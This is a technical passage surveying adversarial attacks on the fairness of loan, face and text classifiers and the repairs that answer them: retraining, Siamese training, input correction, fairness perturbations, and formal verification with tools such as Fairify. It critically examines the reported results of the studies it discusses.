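The weight on gender does not appear in this formula. Even if the bank deleted the gender field and men and women had identical finances, the attack would still open a gap, because it improves the men's records and worsens the women's. A large gap under attack therefore shows that many people are close to the decision boundary, but it does not show that the model treats the groups differently. The attacks on pairs in tabular data avoid this problem by making the same change to both records. RIFair has the problem when it rewords two people's texts differently.

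If an attack on L_DI succeeds completely, the model approves every man and refuses every woman, which also raises L_EOd to its maximum of 2. But an attack can maximize L_EOd without creating any parity gap. Suppose half of each group would repay, and the attack makes every prediction right for women and wrong for men. L_EOd is again 2, but the model approves half of each group. Chai and Wang concentrate on the parity attack for this reason.

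### Where the fairness attack and the accuracy attack agree

An accuracy attack moves each person towards the wrong label, while a parity attack moves each person towards the label that favours the advantaged group. Chai and Wang sort people into eight types by group, true label and current prediction, and find that the two attacks agree on four of them. The current prediction does not affect the direction of either attack, so the table leaves it out and has only four rows, with men as the advantaged group.

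| Person | Accuracy attack | Parity attack | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who would repay | lowers the score | lowers the score | agree |
| Man who would default | raises the score | raises the score | agree |
| Man who would repay | lowers the score | raises the score | opposed |
| Woman who would default | raises the score | lowers the score | opposed |

The woman who scores 0.30 would repay, but both attacks lower her score to −0.30, so the bank wrongly refuses her. A man who would repay scores −0.20, so the bank wrongly refuses him even before an attack. The accuracy attack lowers his score to −0.80, which doesn't change the decision, but the parity attack raises it to 0.40, so the bank correctly approves him. The parity attack also corrects the bank's decision to approve a woman who would default.

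The true biased attack can likewise correct one person's prediction, because it lowers the individual's loss while raising the counterpart's. For a man and his female copy who would both repay, the parity attack also lowers one loss and raises the other. Because the parity attack can change the two records in opposite directions, it also works on a linear model, where the true biased attack's sign rule stalls.

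These corrections can hide the attack from an accuracy test. Once every man gets a loan and no woman does, accuracy is the average of the share of men who would repay and the share of women who would default, weighted by group size. With equal numbers of men and women and a repayment rate of 80% in both groups, accuracy is 50%. If 80% of the men and 20% of the women would repay, accuracy is 80%, which could be higher than before the attack.

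### How far the gap can grow

Chai and Wang's most striking result is on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity portraits. They trained a network to predict gender, with age as the sensitive attribute. The true positive rates for young and older people differed by 0.03 before the attack and by 0.86 after a perturbation of at most 0.1. A small gap on ordinary data therefore doesn't mean the gap will stay small when the data is slightly altered. However, the attack altered the two age groups' data in opposite directions, which alone could account for most of the increase.

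In Chai and Wang's experiments, adding fairness constraints to ordinary training did not prevent such jumps. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked records with their original labels, made the gap grow more slowly, even when the attacks used in training targeted accuracy rather than fairness. Adding a fairness method to adversarial training slowed the growth further.

Chai and Wang also give a theoretical argument that robustness to one attack helps against the other. It starts from the people on whom the attacks agree. Take a woman who would repay and whom the bank approves. Both attacks lower her score, so if the parity attack can hardly move it, neither can the accuracy attack. The argument then extends this protection to a similar man whom the bank rightly approves:

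F(man) ≤ ξ(woman) + Σₜ √n · α · K · d

F(man) is the change in his probability under the accuracy attack, and ξ(woman) is the change in hers under the parity attack. The sum runs over the steps of the attack, n is the number of features, α the step size and d the distance between the two records at each step. The constant K limits how fast the gradient of f can change from one record to another. The result depends mainly on this Lipschitz assumption, which prevents the man's gradient from being much larger than that of a woman with a similar record. Conversely, a matching theorem derives robustness on fairness from robustness on accuracy.

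The bound is useful only if the second term is small. With 100 features, ten steps of 0.01, K = 1 and a distance of 0.5, that term is 0.5, which is half the range of a probability. Many common networks use units that output zero below a threshold, and their gradient jumps at each threshold, so no finite K exists. The proof also relies on a linear approximation and ignores the higher-order terms. Lowering the upper bound reduces the largest change it allows in the man's probability, but doesn't guarantee that his probability moves less.

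The experiments support the claim more directly, but unevenly. The table gives the parity gap under attack for networks trained adversarially on labels adjusted for fairness.

| Dataset | Perturbation in training | Gap without attack | Gap at 0.1 | Gap at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| German Credit | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
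| COMPAS | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

The gap grew least where the training perturbation was largest. On COMPAS, the strongest test attack was 100 times as large as the largest perturbation used in training. Under that attack, the network predicted reoffending for none of the white defendants, and for 85% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend.

The gap on Adult is small, but a better attack might widen it. Before the attack, the network recognised only 27% of the high earners, so it predicted a low income for nearly everyone. The attack should have raised the scores of white people, the advantaged group in this dataset, but their true positive rate fell from 27% to 20%, probably because the gradients pointed in the wrong direction.

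### When fairness training brings people closer to the boundary

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the opposite effect. They asked what happens to a model's robustness when the developer trains it to be fair. Their criterion is accuracy parity, which requires every group to have about the same error rate as the population. They enforce it by adding a penalty to the training loss:

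total loss = average loss + λ · Σₐ | average loss in group a − average loss |

A larger λ means stronger pressure towards equal errors. Tran and colleagues split the error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of people the model misclassifies without any attack. The boundary error is the share it classifies correctly but whose predictions a permitted change can flip.

Tran and colleagues' theoretical example has one feature and two groups with bell-shaped distributions, one narrower than the other. The model uses a threshold to decide which group a record comes from. Suppose the groups are equally large, with means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 3. Their formulas then give these results, and the last column follows from the two distributions.

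| Threshold | Position | Error in the narrow group | Error in the wide group | Boundary error for changes up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.49 | 7% | 43% | 2.8% |
| Equal errors | −0.50 | 31% | 31% | 4.9% |

Equalising the errors requires moving the threshold towards the centre of the narrow group, where records are densest. More people then lie close to the threshold, so a small change to their records flips more predictions. Tran and colleagues prove that, within limits on the two groups' spreads and the size of the attack, the fair threshold and the most robust threshold lie on opposite sides of the most accurate one.

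Image classifiers showed the same tendency. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, the fair models' boundary errors were up to 9% larger than ordinary models'. Tran and colleagues could not compute exact distances to the boundary in these networks, so they used the difference between the two highest output probabilities instead. That difference measures confidence, which can fall without any change in distance, so the higher error under attack is the stronger evidence.

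It is uncertain how far the result applies to lending. In the theoretical example and the experiments with pictures of clothing and everyday objects, the groups are the output classes. For a bank, that would mean equal error rates for people who repay and people who default, which is a different requirement from equal error rates for men and women. The effect also depends on how the records are distributed. If equalising errors requires moving the threshold into a region with few records, fewer people end up close to it.

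Part of the harm comes from the training loss. An ordinary loss grows without limit for records far on the wrong side of the boundary, so a few such records in one group can move the boundary a long way. Tran and colleagues replaced it with the ramp loss, which never exceeds 1, and the fair models then had lower natural and boundary errors.

### Parity as a budget in adversarial training

Rivas and Frank combined adversarial training with a limit on the parity gap. Their attack on Adult records targets only accuracy, but at ε = 0.3 it also widened the parity gap between men and women by 4.91 points for logistic regression and 5.58 points for a small neural network.

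Adversarial training reduced this growth by 85.7% and 89.5%, to 0.70 and 0.58 points. But the gap that existed before any attack hardly changed, going from 18.95 to 18.48 points for the logistic regression and from 18.64 to 18.30 for the network.

To reduce the gap itself, Rivas and Frank set a budget τ. Let q be the average predicted probability for men minus that for women, measured on attacked training records. Training must satisfy

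q² ≤ τ

A budget of 0.015 allows a difference of about 0.12. During training, the penalty for exceeding the budget grows until the model meets it. The budget applies to probabilities, so it does not guarantee any particular gap in decisions.

The table shows the results under attack at ε = 0.3. Balanced accuracy and attack success are percentages, and the gaps are in percentage points. A positive gap favours men. Attack success is the share of correct predictions that the attack makes wrong.

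| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | ordinary | 64.1 | 23.9 | 14.0 | 14.3 |
| Logistic regression | adversarial | 71.9 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 2.4 |
| Logistic regression | adversarial, τ = 0.015 | 67.3 | 9.2 | −2.7 | 1.9 |
| Neural network | ordinary | 62.8 | 24.2 | 6.4 | 18.6 |
| Neural network | adversarial | 74.2 | 18.9 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
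| Neural network | adversarial, τ = 0.015 | 71.1 | 9.6 | −9.8 | 3.0 |

The budget halved the parity gap and lowered accuracy by three to five points. Tightening it further, from τ = 0.025 to τ = 0.005, moved the equal-opportunity gap from 9.8 points in favour of men to 19.9 in favour of women for the logistic regression, and from 1.8 in favour of men to 22.5 in favour of women for the network. At τ = 0.005, both models correctly identified a larger share of high-income women than of high-income men.

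The reversal follows from how the rates fit together. If a share π of a group has a high income, the group's rate of positive predictions is

π · (true positive rate) + (1 − π) · (false positive rate)

Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women have high incomes, and both groups have a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%. The model gives a positive prediction to 25% of the men and 15% of the women. Changing the men's rates to 50% and 5% and the women's to 77% and 12% would bring both groups to 18.5%. This would remove the parity gap but create an equal-opportunity gap of 27 points in favour of women.

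In the experiment, the gap between men and women narrowed mainly because fewer men received positive predictions. On records without an attack, the budget of 0.015 lowered the share of men with a positive prediction from the logistic regression by 8.4 percentage points and raised the share of women by 1.0. Someone who cares about equal treatment may object to closing a gap mainly by making one group worse off.

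The budget at which the sign changes is uncertain. Rivas and Frank trained each model three times, and near the sign change the results varied by about five points between runs. The average gap changed sign for both models at every attack strength, but only 18 of the 24 individual series of runs did. The attack also was not designed to widen the parity gap. A parity attack of the kind Chai and Wang use might undo more of the protection.

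### Whether the findings conflict

Most of the apparent conflict comes from different uses of "fair" and "robust". Tran and colleagues found that adding a fairness penalty to training makes predictions easier to flip. Chai and Wang found that the gap between groups grows more slowly under attack when a model is trained on attacked records. These findings can both be true, since Chai and Wang also found that fairness constraints gave no protection without adversarial training, and Tran and colleagues found that adversarial training improved robustness at every strength of the fairness penalty they tried.

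The results of Rivas and Frank are harder to reconcile with those of Tran and colleagues, which suggest that tightening a fairness requirement should make models easier to attack. In Rivas and Frank's models, attack success fell slightly, from 2.4% to 1.9% and from 3.3% to 3.0%. Accuracy dropped under the fairness budget, but that drop was already present without an attack. The two sets of results do not directly contradict each other, because Rivas and Frank limited the parity gap instead of the difference in error rates and used adversarial training throughout. A direct test would add the same budget to ordinary training, a control that Rivas and Frank list as missing.

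Findings conflict on whether adversarial training makes groups more equal. Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, conclude that robustness on accuracy and robustness on fairness strengthen each other. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), a review, cites several studies in which adversarial training widened the differences in performance between classes. In the experiment by Rivas and Frank, adversarial training raised the logistic regression's equal-opportunity gap on unattacked records from 12.2 to 17.3 points, although the variation between the three runs was nearly as large as the increase.

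There is good evidence of a benefit only in how much the gap between groups grows under attack. The gap on ordinary data can stay the same or widen even when that growth shrinks. A developer who reports only the growth could therefore present a model as fairer when applicants face the same inequality as before.

### Corrupting the training data

Poisoning attacks change a model's training data, whereas all the attacks above change the records given to a finished model. Solans and colleagues treat poisoning as two nested problems. The inner one trains the model on data that include the attacker's record, and the outer one uses gradients to adjust that record until the trained model favours one group as much as possible. In 2021, *Exacerbating algorithmic bias through fairness attacks* proposed a simpler method, which places false records near chosen targets to shift the decision boundary.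 According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary, manipulating 3.2% of a synthetic dataset was enough to make even fairness-constrained training produce significantly unfair models. In *Adversarial Bias* (2025), Chan and Tong copied real records and changed the labels to match each person's group, which raised the parity gap by up to 0.79. They added as many false records as there were real ones to reach that figure, and accuracy fell by up to 0.42 in the same set of tests, so a developer would probably notice. A poisoning attacker needs access to the training data, but afterwards the model treats people unfairly even if nobody alters their applications. The attack in *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), by contrast, needs no access to the training data and exploits biases that a deployed model already has. Comparing approval rates on clean data can reveal the gap that poisoning creates,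 but not whether an attacker or the bank's own lending history caused it.

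## Repairing a model and proving that the repair holds

A developer can add the records from an attack to the training data, with the labels the model should have predicted, and retrain the model. Other repairs change the training objective or alter a person's record before it is fed to the model. Testing can show that a repair helps, but only a mathematical proof can rule out failures that the tests missed.

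### Retraining on the records an attack found

In the RobustFair experiment, Li and colleagues used seven attacks to generate records from people in the training data. They kept the records that were similar enough to the nearest cluster centre, added them to the training set and retrained their networks. The table gives average percentages across the Adult, Bank Marketing, COMPAS and German Credit datasets. The last two columns can be calculated from the first three.

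| Records added | Accurate | Fair | True fair | True biased | False fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 79.3 | 73.0 | 15.4 | 6.3 |
| FGSM | 87.6 | 77.1 | 70.8 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| PGD | 87.4 | 81.0 | 73.6 | 13.8 | 7.4 |
| APGD | 86.9 | 81.9 | 74.4 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| ACG | 86.9 | 77.3 | 71.1 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| ADF | 87.1 | 81.8 | 74.1 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| EIDIG | 87.3 | 74.7 | 68.2 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
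| RobustFair | 87.3 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 7.1 | 8.8 |

Retraining on RobustFair's records raised individual fairness by 9.7 points, compared with 2.5 for ADF's and 1.7 for PGD's. EIDIG's records lowered it by 4.6 points. RobustFair's records also halved the share of true biased predictions, but the share of false fair predictions rose from 6.3% to 8.8%. About a quarter of the gain in fairness therefore comes from people who now get the same wrong prediction as their counterparts. Li and colleagues describe accuracy as uncompromised, although it fell by 1.1 points.

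The comparison does not isolate the quality of the records. RobustFair generated several times as many records as ADF or EIDIG when Li and colleagues counted failures, so its networks may also have been retrained on more extra data. The labels came from different sources too, as they did in those counts. A fairer test would take the same number of records from each attack and label them all the same way.

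Most of the retrained networks did best at a similarity threshold of 0.85, out of six tested. Li and colleagues attribute this to higher thresholds adding more records and eventually letting in dissimilar ones. But under their selection rule, a higher threshold keeps fewer records and only the most similar, so the reason for the peak at 0.85 is still unclear.

The repair also has to include the member of the pair whose prediction is wrong. In the toy loan model, after a step of 0.2, the bank approves the man and refuses his female copy. His record is the true biased one, and its prediction is already right. If the developer adds only his record to the training data, labelled "approve", the next training step raises the weight on being a man, because that raises his score.

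### Retraining against RIFair

The retraining results for RobustFair describe ordinary test data and do not show how the repaired networks would fare under a new attack. The results for RIFair have the opposite gap. Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 training biographies from Bias in Bios, added the results to the training set and retrained all four classifiers. They then measured how often RIFair's test pairs still produced each failure:

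| Failure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| True biased | 25.9% | 13.5% |
| False fair | 42.9% | 30.6% |
| False biased | 31.5% | 15.5% |

Retraining halved both kinds of biased result but cut false fair results by less than a third. Li and colleagues do not report accuracy on unaltered biographies or the results of any other attack. Accuracy probably did not collapse, because a classifier that gave everybody the same occupation would have produced more false fair results. Accuracy could still have fallen by a few points without being noticed.

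The improvement may also be specific to RIFair's vocabulary. The training and test pairs both use synonyms that came from the same language model and passed the same filter, so the classifiers may have learned just those synonyms. Running TextFooler on the retrained classifiers, or RIFair with a new list of synonyms, would test this. It is also unclear whether Li and colleagues reran the attack on each retrained classifier. If they reused pairs built to fool the original classifiers, a new search would probably find more failures.

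### Training on every counterpart at once

Siamese training, which Li and colleagues introduced together with accurate fairness, creates all the counterparts of each person in the training data, gives them that person's label, and trains the model on the whole set together. It therefore does not need an attack to find the bad pairs first. The name comes from Siamese networks, which are copies of one network that share their weights and process several inputs in parallel.

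For person i with label yᵢ and counterparts vᵢⱼ, the training problem is to minimise

Σᵢ Σⱼ l(yᵢ, f(vᵢⱼ))

subject to D(yᵢ, f(vᵢⱼ)) ≤ K · d(vᵢ, vᵢⱼ) for every i and j

The constraint is the definition of accurate fairness. To enforce it, Li and colleagues attach a multiplier λᵢⱼ to each counterpart and add λᵢⱼ · (D − K · d) to the loss. Each round of training lowers this total by changing the weights, then updates the multipliers with a step size η:

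λᵢⱼ ← max(0, λᵢⱼ + η · (D − K · d))

A counterpart that violates the constraint gets a larger multiplier and therefore more influence on the next round. For the person's own record, d is zero, so any remaining error raises the multiplier further. Training puts more and more weight on people whose predictions disagree with their labels. If a loan officer recorded the wrong label, this increasing weight pushes the model toward reproducing it.

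In logistic regression, the added counterparts are enough to remove the direct effect of gender, even without the constraint. This holds if the loan model has a constant term and the training data contain a male and a female version of every applicant, both with the same label.

1. Fit the model with the weight on gender fixed at zero. Both versions of applicant i then have the same probability Pᵢ.
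2. At the best fit, the derivative of the total loss with respect to the constant term is zero. This derivative is 2 · Σᵢ (Pᵢ − yᵢ), so Σᵢ (Pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0.
3. The derivative with respect to the gender weight involves only the male versions, and it is also Σᵢ (Pᵢ − yᵢ), or zero.
4. The loss is convex, so no other gender weight gives a lower loss.

The result is the same model that the bank would get by deleting the gender field.

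A neural network has no such guarantee, because the method of multipliers assumes a convex problem and training a neural network is non-convex. The constraints also cover only the people in the training data. Li and colleagues therefore tested the method on three-layer networks. The table shows averages over Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, in per cent. SenSeI and SenSR are earlier methods for training individually fair models.

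| Training | Accurate | Fair | True fair | True biased | False fair | False biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.1 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 2.4 |
| Siamese | 87.4 | 98.6 | 86.7 | 0.8 | 11.9 | 0.7 |
| SenSeI | 85.1 | 99.4 | 84.8 | 0.3 | 14.6 | 0.3 |
| SenSR | 64.8 | 82.2 | 54.9 | 9.9 | 27.3 | 7.9 |

Siamese training removed more than three-quarters of the biased predictions without visibly reducing accuracy. The share of wrong predictions barely changed, falling from 12.9% to 12.6%, and nearly all of those that remain are false fair (equal but wrong). SenSeI made predictions slightly more equal than Siamese training did, but it also produced more false fair predictions.

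The same happened on a larger scale with the Ctrip booking data. In the five-layer network, the true fair share rose from 28% to 64% and the false fair share from 7% to 32%. Accuracy stayed at about 66%, so about a third of the customers still got wrong predictions, but these predictions no longer depended on their consumption habits.

The method takes a lot of computation when people have many counterparts. With 710 versions of each person, the 45,222 records in Adult become 32 million. Li and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation because it uses only the highest and lowest value of each sensitive attribute. It did about as well, with 98.4% of predictions fair and 87.6% accurate. This makes sense if predictions rise or fall steadily with age, but the version could miss unfairness in a model that treats 40-year-olds differently from both the youngest and the oldest applicants.

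### Training against the worst counterpart

A loss summed over all counterparts can hide a single bad one. Suppose a German Credit applicant has 102 versions, of which 101 have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 2.0. The average loss is only 0.12, even though the model makes a confident wrong prediction for the version with a loss of 2.0.

SenSR, which Yurochkin, Bower and Sun published in 2020, trains against the worst case instead. It uses distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss on the least favourable version of the training data within set limits. If the only permitted changes are to the sensitive attributes, the problem becomes

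minimise Σᵢ maxⱼ l(yᵢ, f(vᵢⱼ))

For the applicant with 102 versions, training now reduces only the loss of 2.0. The inner maximisation searches for the counterpart on which the model does worst. This is similar to the true biased problem in RAFair, except that it does not change the ordinary features. Each round of training therefore runs a small attack and then repairs the model.

SenSR's poor results in the table are weak evidence against this idea. The networks that Li and colleagues trained with it were less fair on average than ordinary ones, and their fairness varied by ±19 points. A working method for increasing fairness would be unlikely to do this, so the settings probably did not suit these datasets.

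### Correcting the record instead of the model

A bank that cannot retrain its model could instead change the records it feeds into it. Li and colleagues propose this as a defence against RAFair. After the attack, they perturb each record again to make the predictions correct and equal, looking for a change δ that minimises D(y, f(v′)) for every counterpart v′ of the changed record.

The method uses the fourth combination in RAFair's sign rules, which lowers both people's losses. In the loan model, an attack with a step of 0.2 left the woman at −0.30 and her male copy at 0.10. Moving each feature back by 0.2 returns the woman to 0.30 and her copy to 0.70, and the bank approves both.

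The headline result is a rise in the true fair share from 22.4% to 80.8%. These two figures probably measure different things. The 22.4% appears to count a person as true fair only if all three attack modes failed. The 80.8% cannot be a count of that kind, because it is higher than the 69.4% that remained true fair after correction of the false fair attack alone. A comparison within each mode is safer:

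| Attack | True fair after the attack | True fair after correction |
|---|---|---|
| RAFair, true biased | 66.9% | 90.6% |
| RAFair, false fair | 27.7% | 69.4% |
| RAFair, false biased | 60.0% | 91.3% |

The average gain over the three modes is 32 points, still large but well short of 58.

Li and colleagues report that, after correction, the records from APGD, ACG, ADF and DICE gave identical results, down to the last digit in every class. Before correction, the records differed a great deal, with between 39% and 72% of predictions true fair depending on the attack, so the identical results suggest an error in the experiment or in the table.

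A more basic problem is that the correction uses the true label. The networks were right about 99.5% of people after the APGD records were corrected, but about only 88.3% of the untouched seeds. The correction therefore not only undoes the attack but also pushes each prediction towards the true label, which a bank using the model would not know.

Replacing the true label with the model's own prediction does not solve the problem. The attacked woman's prediction is "refuse", so correcting towards that label lowers both scores by 0.6, to −0.90 and −0.50. The bank now refuses both her and her copy, which turns a false biased result into a false fair one. If a real man with the same finances applies, his prediction is "approve", and the correction raises his score to 0.70 and his copy's to 0.30. Each corrected record passes the fairness test, yet the bank refuses the woman and approves the man.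 An auditor should therefore run the whole system, including the correction, separately on each person's original record.

### A perturbation learned in advance

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness-aware Adversarial Perturbation Towards Bias Mitigation for Deployed Deep Models*, leave the deployed model unchanged and train a generator, a neural network that adds a small perturbation to a photograph. They need labels to train the generator, but once trained, it needs only the photograph.

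The method treats the deployed model as two parts, one that extracts features from the image and one that turns the features into a label. A second new network, the discriminator, tries to recognise the person's gender from the extracted features. The generator learns to defeat it by minimising

−(discriminator's error) − α · (discriminator's uncertainty) + β · (deployed model's error)

With the first term alone, the generator could make women's features look like men's, and the discriminator would confidently predict the wrong gender. The second term rewards perturbations that make the discriminator's predictions uncertain. The last term uses the true labels in the training data to keep the deployed model accurate.

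Wang and colleagues tested this on face photographs, with a limit of 0.05 on the change to each pixel. On CelebA, the model that predicted whether a face was "attractive" had a parity gap of 0.50 between men and women and an equalized-odds difference of 0.57. The perturbation reduced these to 0.27 and 0.06, and accuracy fell from 82.4% to 79.7%. Training a new model to be fair gave almost the same figures, but the perturbation did not require access to the model's weights for retraining.

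The generator needs the deployed model's gradients during training. To test it without them, Wang and colleagues trained it on their own models and then sent about 20,000 perturbed images to two commercial face-analysis services. The equalized-odds difference for smile detection fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on both. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points on Alibaba's service and by 2.9 points on Baidu's.

All these figures compare groups. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a person and a similar counterpart get the same prediction, and hiding gender from the model on average does not ensure this for each individual. The idea could be applied to loan records, but the bank would then be basing decisions on incomes and savings it had altered itself, which is much harder to justify than slightly changing pixels.

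### Why a failed attack proves nothing

One discriminatory pair is enough to prove that a model is unfair, but rerunning the attack after any of these repairs and finding no failures does not prove that none remain. The attack may have missed some. For example, RAFair's biased modes stall on any logistic regression, and ADF found far fewer instances than GRFT in networks trained on flipped copies.

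The attack that supplied a model's retraining data is especially likely to miss the failures that remain after retraining. Retraining may fix failures in the directions that attack searches but leave failures in other directions. It can also make the network so confident that its gradients vanish, which stops a gradient attack before it finds the remaining failures.

Random sampling can put a statistical limit on the failure rate. If n records drawn at random contain no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 10,000 records, the limit is 0.03%. The smallest dataset in Du and Chen's study allows 9.2 million different records, so up to about 2,800 of them could still fail. The rule does not apply to records from an attack, because they are not a random sample.

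### How a verifier proves equal treatment

A verifier works with whole ranges of inputs instead of single records. Take all applicants in the loan model with income between 0.5 and 0.7, savings between 0.2 and 0.4 and a loan amount between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest score for a woman in this range is

1.0 · 0.5 + 0.8 · 0.2 − 1.2 · 0.3 = 0.30

The lowest score for a man is 0.70, so the bank approves everyone in the range, regardless of gender. This short calculation covers every possible record in the range, so there is no need to check the infinitely many records one by one.

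For a neural network, the verifier computes such ranges layer by layer. The ranges can become too wide because the method doesn't track how neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both output x, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but if the verifier has only the bounds 0 and 1 for each neuron, it computes a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the input range in half narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5. Verifiers therefore divide the input space into many partitions and examine each one separately.

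Fairify, which Biswas and Rajan published in 2023, combines partitions with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. The conditions describe a violation: ordinary features x within their permitted ranges, and two sets of sensitive values s₁ and s₂, such that

f(x, s₁) ≠ f(x, s₂)

Any solution the solver finds is a discriminatory pair. If the solver proves that none exists, the model treats all similar counterparts in that partition equally. If the solver runs out of time, the partition remains undecided.

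*Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that Fairify, tested on 25 classifiers from three prediction tasks, proved 19 unfair, left six undecided and proved none fair. For one Adult classifier with 85% accuracy, Fairify took 178 minutes to examine 21 of the input space's 16,000 partitions. It found violations in 15 of those 21 and left the other six undecided. At that speed, examining the whole input space would take about 94 days. Although one violation is enough to prove a classifier unfair, a developer must check every partition to prove a repaired model fair.

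FairQuant, a verifier from 2025, tracks ranges symbolically and refines them step by step. According to Zhang and Sun, it too leaves some of the input space undecided.

### Training that preserves fairness

Zhang and Sun start with a network that is easy to prove fair, then train it in a way meant to keep it fair, to avoid having to verify the trained network. Their standard network has five hidden layers with 124 neurons in total.

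At the start, the weights are small random numbers. Fairify proved that such networks treat all similar counterparts equally, taking from 2.3 minutes for German Credit to 38.1 minutes for Adult. But these networks were of little use. The one for Adult was 75.4% accurate, about as accurate as predicting a low income for everybody.

During training, the method randomises the sensitive attribute. With m possible values, it keeps a person's true value with probability

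p = e^γ / (e^γ + m − 1)

and otherwise substitutes one of the other values at random. Zhang and Sun choose γ so that certain gradients cancel out on average over the sensitive values. In a logistic regression with gender coded as −1 or +1, this requires p = ½, so a coin toss replaces the person's gender.

Training on Adult for 100 rounds with this method took 122 seconds, only 2% longer than ordinary training. Zhang and Sun also trained a network with 8.4 million parameters, which reached an accuracy of 84.9%.

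They compare it with three earlier methods that give narrower guarantees. LCIFR, from 2020, learns to map similar people to nearby internal representations and certifies equal treatment in a small region around a given record. MILP, from 2022, certifies the largest possible change in the model's output. U-DIF, from 2023, gives a guarantee for populations whose distribution is close to a given one. The table shows the percentage of test predictions that stayed the same when the sensitive attribute changed, and the percentage that were accurate.

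| Training | Adult, gender: equal | Adult: accurate | COMPAS, race: equal | COMPAS: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 72.5 |
| LCIFR | 100.0 | 83.1 | 100.0 | 66.4 |
| MILP | 94.7 | 83.1 | 95.7 | 56.0 |
| U-DIF | 99.7 | 83.2 | 100.0 | 55.4 |
| Zhang and Sun | 100.0 | 83.2 | 100.0 | 67.8 |

On COMPAS, U-DIF treated everybody equally but was no more accurate than the untrained starting network, which scored 55.6%. Zhang and Sun's method was the most accurate of the four, though its accuracy was still almost five points below that of ordinary training. Since all its test predictions were equal, the 32% that were wrong were all false fair (equal but wrong).

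Zhang and Sun report their largest improvement on a dataset of law students, where the share of equal predictions rose from 25.6% to 100%. The 25.6% is hard to reconcile with the ordinary network's accuracy of 84.4%. If changing gender reversed three-quarters of the predictions, and the dataset had equal numbers of men and women with similar records and results, accuracy could be at most about 63%. The 25.6% may be so low because the copies contained a gender code that was absent from the training data.

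### A gap in the guarantee

Zhang and Sun's main theorem shows that a network that starts fair is "expected" to be fair after one update, because the unwanted changes cancel out on average. In any actual update they cancel only approximately, so the theorem is weaker than Zhang and Sun's statement that such a network is guaranteed to stay fair.

A logistic regression shows the size of the effect. Suppose the weight on gender starts at zero and each training step uses 64 people whose recorded gender comes from a coin toss. At the start, the error P − y is typically about 0.5 in size, so the average gradient for the gender weight is typically about 0.5/√64, or 0.06. With Zhang and Sun's learning rate of 0.01, one step changes the weight by about 0.0006. The scores of a man and his female copy then differ by about 0.0012, and they get different decisions if the decision threshold lies between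 their scores.

Zhang and Sun use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability of large deviations. The bound falls as the sample grows but never reaches zero, and the deviations can add up over thousands of steps. Their argument also uses a linear approximation, which leaves a small error at each step. The perfect scores on test data are good evidence that violations are rare, but they do not prove that the input space contains none. Running Fairify on the finished network could determine whether any exist, but Zhang and Sun consider this unnecessary and report no such check.

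For tabular data, a developer can get the full guarantee more simply by leaving the sensitive fields out of the model. Any two records that differ only in those fields then get the same output, with no extra time and no verifier. The model can still use proxies, but a certificate that covers only changes to the sensitive fields does not rule them out either. Zhang and Sun do not compare their method with this option, so it is unclear whether theirs is more accurate. The case for certified training is stronger for data such as text and photographs, where the sensitive information cannot simply be deleted, but their experiments do not cover these.

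### Proving accuracy and equality together

The guarantees that Zhang and Sun describe do not cover accuracy. Even if a model treats all counterparts equally and classifies a given person correctly, an attack can make it classify that person wrongly. If the bank removes gender from the loan model, the woman and her copy both score 0.30, and a step of 0.2 lowers both scores to −0.30. The model then wrongly refuses them both, although it still treats them equally.

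Accuracy is also harder to define for the whole input space, because most invented records have no known right answer. A proof of both fairness and accuracy therefore has to start from people with known labels and assume that the label stays the same within a small neighbourhood around each person.

With that assumption, existing tools would be enough in principle. Robust accurate fairness in its strict form is ordinary robustness for every counterpart, so an auditor could run one of the many verifiers for ordinary robustness once for each of a person's counterparts. For Adult, this means up to 710 proofs per person, and a single failed proof leaves the case undecided.

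A local certificate like LCIFR's could shorten the auditor's work. If it proves that every record in the neighbourhood gets the same label, for all sensitive values, the auditor only has to check that the person's own prediction is right to show that every prediction in the neighbourhood is right.

In the loan model, the calculation that showed where robust accurate fairness fails for the woman and her male copy also proves that it holds when each money feature changes by less than 0.1. Within that limit, no attack can produce a biased or false fair result for this pair.

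An attack gives an upper bound on the share of applicants for whom the model's predictions stay both correct and equal, and a verifier gives a lower bound. Suppose an attack finds a failure for 60 out of 100 applicants, and a verifier proves that 25 others are safe. The share then lies between 25% and 40%. The remaining 15 applicants are unresolved, so a stronger attack or a more precise verifier would be worth trying on them.
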